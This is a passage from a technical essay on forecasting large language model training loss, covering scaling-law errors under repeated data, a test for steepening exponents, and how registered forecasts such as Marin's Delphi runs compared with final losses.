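| Muennighoff (repeated) | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.060 |
| TinyStories (repeated) | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.336 | 0.183 |

The broken power law does badly partly because it has to combine model size and data into a single measure of scale. Bryant and Liu's law is the best of these on three of the four sets, but even its 6% error on Muennighoff's runs is large. At the running example's target, 6% of the loss is 0.12 nats, which is all of the reducible loss. Qin and colleagues had similar trouble when they fitted their law only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. Its error on models with 60 to 600 million was 0.079, compared with 0.048 on the runs used for the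 fit. They call this a clean transfer, which seems generous for a loss forecast.

Using small models to choose the number of passes over the data can be much worse. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a specialised corpus of 100 million tokens with general web text and varied the number of passes over the corpus. The number that suited a model with 80 million parameters was far too high for one with 520 million. Reusing it raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 nats on medical text and 2.49 on legal text, compared with the best count tested. On a third corpus, of scientific and mathematical text, the larger model's loss was about 0.5 nats lower with 8 passes than with 16, in all twelve paired comparisons and with half the compute.

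A simple formula fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters did better when extrapolated over a shorter distance. The counts chosen with it for a 200-million-parameter model, fixed before training, gave losses within 0.04 nats of those at the best count tested on both the medical and the legal text.

Some of the damage comes from the training recipe. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, discourages memorisation, and Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the standard amount cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. Someone tuning on small runs would not have chosen this setting, because it raises the loss when text is fresh. With 500 million unique tokens, the standard setting was slightly better than the higher one at 10^19 FLOP (perplexity 18.52 against 18.75) but clearly worse at 3 × 10^19 (18.16 against 16.63).

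Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, went further and retuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size, using only 200 million tokens. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had done worse than one with 600 million. After retuning, the loss fell smoothly again, as a power law with an exponent of 1.02 in model size and a floor of 3.43 nats. This is a different regime from the one the Chinchilla law describes, with an exponent three times as large and a floor nearly twice as high, and it resembles Bahri's variance-limited scaling. (The match is loose. An exponent of 1 in width would be only about 1/2 in parameters, although linear models do have an exponent of 1 in parameters.)

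*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises the laws of Lovelace's group and of Bryant and Liu for keeping hyperparameters fixed across scales. The overfitting terms in those laws may therefore overestimate the loss for a developer who retunes at each scale.

### A test for steepening

Log–log plots of the reducible loss offer a partial check. Suppose the reducible loss is a sum of terms a_i·C^(−α_i), and every coefficient a_i is positive. The local exponent, which is the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes, is then an average of the α_i, with each term weighted by its share of the reducible loss. As compute grows, the terms with larger exponents shrink faster and lose their share, so the average falls. More precisely, it falls at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents:

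d(local exponent)/d(ln C) = −Σ w_i·(α_i − average)²

The right-hand side is never positive, so the curve can flatten but not steepen. With its correction term, the running example's local exponent falls from 0.200 at 10^19 FLOP to 0.184 at 10^21 and 0.171 at 10^25. Compute-optimal runs under the Chinchilla or Skaling law follow a single power, so their local exponent stays constant.

If a plot does steepen, there are four likely explanations:

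1. One of the terms is negative. A logarithm in the leading term, as in one version of the quantization model, has the same effect.
2. The assumed floor is too high. Subtracting 1.9 instead of 1.8 in the plain running example gives exponents of 0.186 and then 0.196 over the small runs, and an average of 0.34 from there to the target.
3. The recipe improved between runs.
4. A new regime has begun.

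The forecaster can rule out the floor by checking the observed exponent, which depends only on the drops in loss from run to run. These drops are again a sum of positive powers, so the observed exponent can only fall. This version of the check also catches some curves that flatten too suddenly. In the example whose exponent falls to 1/12, the observed exponent is 0.167 until the run at 10^23 FLOP, where it jumps to 0.43. The loss seems to be approaching a new, higher floor. In the example whose exponent rises to 1/4, the observed exponent drops to 0.03, then rises at the next run.

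With four runs from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP and seed noise of 0.0027 nats, the change in the observed exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test would detect only large changes. It also can't detect changes outside the range that the runs cover.

The assumption fails in at least one real case. In Li and colleagues' Farseer law, the local exponent of the model-size term doubles from 0.08 at 100 million parameters to 0.16 at 6.4 billion, even before subtracting any floor. But this term is the estimated loss with unlimited data, so the steepening may come from how the formula extrapolates the data term.

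### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Language-model loss has been remarkably smooth so far, which is the best reply to these concerns. Some of Kaplan and colleagues' trends covered more than seven orders of magnitude, and the breaks in this section come mostly from repeated data, small artificial tasks or theory. Abilities such as four-digit addition can appear abruptly even while the average loss changes smoothly. Krajewski and colleagues cite a milder example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which performance on individual programming problems sometimes got worse with scale although the average trend was smooth. They also note that some apparently sudden abilities are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, while others may be real breaks at particular values of the loss.

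Loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly, largely because it is averaged over many tokens, as with the many small steps of the quantization model. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats. The average loss falls by only 0.0003 nats, about a ninth of the seed noise. Bending the curve by 0.05 nats would take, for example, a simultaneous improvement of 1 nat on one token in twenty.

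This protects a forecast against many separate breaks at different scales, but not against a single cause that affects most tokens at once, such as running out of text or an optimiser that stops working well in larger models.

A rough calculation shows how strongly past smooth curves support an extrapolation. Suppose breaks occur at random, at an unknown constant rate per order of magnitude, and that every rate was equally plausible beforehand. After seven orders of magnitude without a break, the probability of another four without one is 7/(7 + 4), or about 64%. The exact figure matters less than the assumption that the next four will resemble the last seven. Most of the smooth curves come from runs that saw each token once, so they are weak evidence about a target run that will be the first in its series to train on repeated text.

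## How loss forecasts have fared against large runs

Researchers usually test a scaling law by fitting it to their smaller runs and predicting larger ones that have already finished. Because they know the results, they can try several formulas, leave out runs that don't fit, and publish the version that works best, perhaps without realizing it. With a registered forecast, they publish the predicted loss before the run starts and can't change it afterwards.

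Most of the errors in the earlier sections, including those of the Skaling law, come from runs that had already finished. A test from particle physics also used finished runs. A law fitted to small models predicted the losses of five held-out models, with up to 113 times the fitted compute, to within 0.66%. Forecasts registered in advance are harder to find for large language models.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

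OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. It fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives neither the forecast's error nor GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI published the forecast only after it knew the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made other forecasts that failed.

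Meta used small runs to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024. It trained models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated the best size to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast was 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. A single run can't confirm such a forecast, since it doesn't show how other sizes would have done. Meta also forecast the model's accuracy on a science benchmark by predicting its loss on the correct answers and converting that loss to accuracy. The model did slightly better than forecast.

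### Delphi

Marin, a project that began at Stanford in 2024 and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its code, data and training logs. In 2026 it released Delphi, a series of models built to test forecasting. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a recipe that turns a compute budget into a full set of training settings, a suite of models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. Will Held and the Marin community give the full account in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.

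The small runs used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At each budget, the team trained models of several sizes to find the one with the lowest loss, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep compute the same. Some of the models were deliberately far from the best size. One run that Marin lists at 3 × 10^20 FLOP trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter.

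The target run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens. It used 10^23 FLOP, about 330 times the compute of the largest of the small runs, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the registered forecast. The team also trained models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, with several random seeds, and excluded them from the fit.

The recipe has few settings that could suit the small models but not the large one. Its optimiser keeps the overall size of each internal weight matrix fixed at its starting value, so there is no weight decay to tune. A transfer rule sets the learning rate for each model size and lowers it further for longer runs, in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.3. This correction alone divides the learning rate by about five between the rule's reference length of 2.5 billion tokens and the target's 628 billion.

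Marin's previous large run, a 32-billion-parameter model, had gone much less smoothly. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team launched it without tuning its settings first. The loss kept spiking, and they had to change the model partway through, notably by normalising the queries and keys inside attention. Delphi's models have this normalisation from the start.

### How good is an error of 0.2%?

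Suppose the plain running example (floor 1.8, exponent 1/6) describes a ladder of runs like Delphi's, at 3 × 10^18, 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The losses are 3.267, 2.799 and 2.481 nats, and the true loss at 10^23 FLOP is 2.059. The table compares an error of Delphi's size with the errors of three actual forecasts. The last column gives the ratio between the target's compute and the compute at which the true loss equals the forecast.

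| Forecast | Error (nats) | Share of total loss | Share of reducible loss | Error as a factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any forecast 0.2% too low | −0.004 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| One elimination, exponent 0.15 instead of 1/6 | −0.027 | 1.3% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Power law without a floor, through the end runs | −0.305 | 15% | 118% | No amount is enough |
| No improvement on the largest small run | +0.422 | 21% | 163% | 330 |

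The last two rows are naive forecasts, which are easy to beat. The second row is more instructive. Its error is only 1.3%, but that is a tenth of the loss that more compute could still remove. It corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in compute, which would matter a great deal to a developer choosing between two designs.

Delphi's error of 0.2% is very good by any of these measures. Setting the floor 0.1 nats too low and refitting the exponent to the end runs would cause an error of 1.7% over this distance. Noise alone could also easily cause an error larger than 0.2%. With seed noise of 0.0027 nats and an exponent estimated from three single runs, the forecast at 10^23 would have a standard error of 0.018 nats, or 0.9%. Delphi's fit used many more runs, which average out some of the noise, but reducing 0.9% to 0.2% this way would take about 20 repeats at each scale. Some of the accuracy may therefore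 be luck, and one target run isn't enough to tell how much.

### The mixture-of-experts runs

Marin's next forecasts were for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so their compute depends on the active parameters. The first model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and trained on a trillion tokens with about 10^23 FLOP. Liang (2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, and the final loss was lower. Hall puts it within 1% of the forecast, so it must have been between about 2.23 and 2.252.

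A loss lower than forecast is still a forecast error, even though it benefits the people training the model. In the running example, a loss 1% below the forecast at 10^23 FLOP is a miss of 8% of the reducible loss, equivalent to using about 1.6 times the compute. A team can easily beat its forecast by registering a cautious one. To show that its method is unbiased, it would need a series of forecasts that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by similar amounts.

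*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a second run, Snowball, also ended within 1% of its target loss. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. The two runs used nearly the same compute, but the first trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter and Snowball on about 5,000. Their losses can't be compared with each other, because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict.

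The largest run is harder to judge. On November 5, 2026, Marin finished pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Before the run ended, the team published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. In early September, a few weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was following the predictions.

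Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a "lower bound on performance", because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. They changed the data mixture partway through and later extended the context length from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. A much worse score than forecast would still count against the method, but a better one wouldn't be evidence either way, since the changes could explain the gain. The team could have separated the effect of the changes from the forecast's error by repeating some small runs with the same changes and issuing a second forecast.

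The choice of architecture also made these forecasts easier. Dial says that the two earlier mixture-of-experts models had trained stably, and that a very different design would have lacked this evidence, so it would have needed a larger advantage to be worth adopting. That is sensible for a team with a deadline, but it means the record provides little evidence about forecasts for a new kind of architecture.

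### Holding out the largest small runs

A developer can test a forecasting method by predicting the loss of runs left out of the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this for a further stage of training, measuring the final loss on mathematical text. It fits a power law with a floor to runs from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and compares the forecasts with results at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Readers can remove the floor, or drop the largest runs from the fit and see the forecasts get worse.

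In the running example with its correction term, this check clearly shows that the formula is incomplete, but it understates the error in the final forecast. One elimination on the runs at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, with the exponent fixed at 1/6, forecasts a loss of 2.387 nats at 10^21, where the actual loss is 2.422. With seed noise of 0.0027 nats, the miss of 0.035 is about six times its standard error, so the forecaster would know that the formula was missing something. The final forecast at 10^25, made from the two larger runs, is off by 0.064.

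Held-out runs are no longer a fair test once the developer has used them to choose between formulas, which is a good reason to set the largest run aside until the formula is chosen.

A loss forecast assumes that the target run will train normally, so a developer should also check for instabilities. Dial's team found several in small models. With one optimiser setting, the gradients for the token embeddings looked fine at the chosen learning rate, where the largest spike was about 6 times the median. Raising that learning rate by 20% increased the largest spike to 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased it to 700 times. In another case, after the team had removed a penalty on large output scores, the loss blew up only in models trained on far more text than is optimal for their size, so compute-optimal small runs would not have revealed the problem.

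### Following the observed exponent

The observed exponent should stay roughly constant along the ladder of runs if the loss is a single power law plus a floor. Checking this takes at least four runs, because each estimate of the exponent needs three.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports losses in bits per byte for four runs, labelled e21 to e24, on three kinds of held-out text. The table treats successive labels as tenfold steps in compute. Its exponents and forecasts are calculated from the published losses, and the forecasts for e24 use only the earlier runs.

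| Text | Losses, e21 to e24 | Exponent, first three runs | Exponent, last three runs | Forecast for e24, estimated exponent | Forecast for e24, exponent 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246, 0.222, 0.202, 0.194 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.185 | 0.188 |
| Research papers | 0.527, 0.463, 0.407, 0.383 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.358 | 0.369 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.890, 0.770, 0.647, 0.587 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.521 | 0.563 |

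The exponent is far from constant. On all three texts, the last tenfold step lowered the loss by less than half as much as the step before. Forecasts with an estimated exponent are 4% to 11% too low after a single step, many times larger than Delphi's error over a ratio of 330. Fixing the exponent at 1/6 reduces the errors to between 3% and 4%, which supports using a fixed exponent when there are only a few runs.

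Uneven spacing between the runs explains part of the jump. Magic says the run matching DeepSeek V4 Pro, apparently the third of these, used about half of GPT-3's compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That would make the step from e22 to e23 16-fold. If the other steps were tenfold, a constant exponent of 1/6 would make the last drop 1.8 times smaller than the one before. The actual drops are 2.0 to 2.5 times smaller.

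The rest could come from a floor in the loss, a change in the recipe or data, or poorer tuning of the largest run. The agreement between the three texts doesn't help much, because all three sets of losses come from the same four models, and one badly tuned model would affect them all. Magic's chart extends the fitted curve past its largest run, and a forecaster should want an explanation for the last step before relying on that extension.

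### The grid convergence index

Engineers who simulate fluid flow face a similar problem when they can't afford a finer mesh. In 1994 Patrick Roache proposed that they report a grid convergence index, which turns Richardson's estimate of the remaining error into a cautious error band:

GCI = F·|f₂ − f₁|/[f₁·(r^p − 1)]

Here f₁ is the result on the finer mesh, f₂ the result on the coarser one, r the refinement ratio and p the exponent. F is a safety factor, usually 3 when the engineer assumes a value for p and 1.25 when the engineer has confirmed it using three meshes.

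When applied directly to training loss, the index measures how far the loss is from the floor. It is 30% for the 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP runs in the running example, with F = 1.25. An engineer would take 30% as a sign that the mesh was much too coarse.

For a finite target, we can apply the same safety factor to the predicted drop instead. The formula predicts a drop of 0.437 nats between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, so a 25% margin is 0.109 nats on either side of the forecast of 1.920. This margin would cover the regime changes in the previous section, which moved the target's loss by 0.093 nats in one direction and 0.053 in the other. But it is almost as large as the target's reducible loss of 0.12 nats, and the 25% came from experience with fluid simulations and nobody has calibrated it on training runs.

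Engineers also compare the index for two successive pairs of meshes. If the leading term dominates, the coarser pair's index divided by the finer pair's should be close to r^p. This is circular when p is calculated from the same three results, because p is then chosen to make the drops agree, so the test needs an exponent from theory or from other runs. In the running example with its correction term, the ratio of successive drops is 1.62, about 10% above the 1.47 that an exponent of 1/6 requires.

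Statistical error bars also need checking. In a simulation based on the Pythia models, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the losses at all the held-out larger scales simultaneously only 61% of the time. Ten independent, correct 95% intervals would all succeed about 60% of the time, but errors along a fitted curve tend to rise and fall together, so correct intervals should do better than that. The paper's alternative, conformal prediction, sets the interval's width from the errors on data kept out of the fit. Like any hold-out test, it can fail if errors behave differently at the target's scale.

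### Tested scales and frontier compute

According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run would take 1,000 times the compute of Delphi's target and about 40 times that of Marin's largest model. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were closer to the frontier and involved larger extrapolation ratios, but OpenAI published no error figure, and Meta forecast model size and benchmark accuracy.

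Extrapolating from Delphi's ladder to 10^26 FLOP would mean a ratio of about 330,000. To keep the ratio at 330, a developer would need small runs of up to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times Delphi's target. The largest would use only 0.3% of the final run's compute, so a frontier developer could run several of that size.

For the same ratio of compute, the loss falls less at larger scales, so there is less to predict. In the running example, it falls by 0.42 nats between 3 × 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP, but by only 0.13 between 3 × 10^23 and 10^26. A forecaster could therefore have a smaller percentage error at the frontier without being more skilled. A 0.2% error in the loss would be 4.6% of the reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP, compared with 1.6% at 10^23, and would be equivalent to changing compute by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.1.

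Noise also matters more there. If seed noise stayed at 0.0027 nats, extrapolating from three single runs with an estimated exponent would again give a standard error of 0.018 nats, which is 7% of the reducible loss at 10^23 FLOP but 22% at 10^26. Larger models may well have less seed noise, but a developer would have to repeat some expensive runs to find out.
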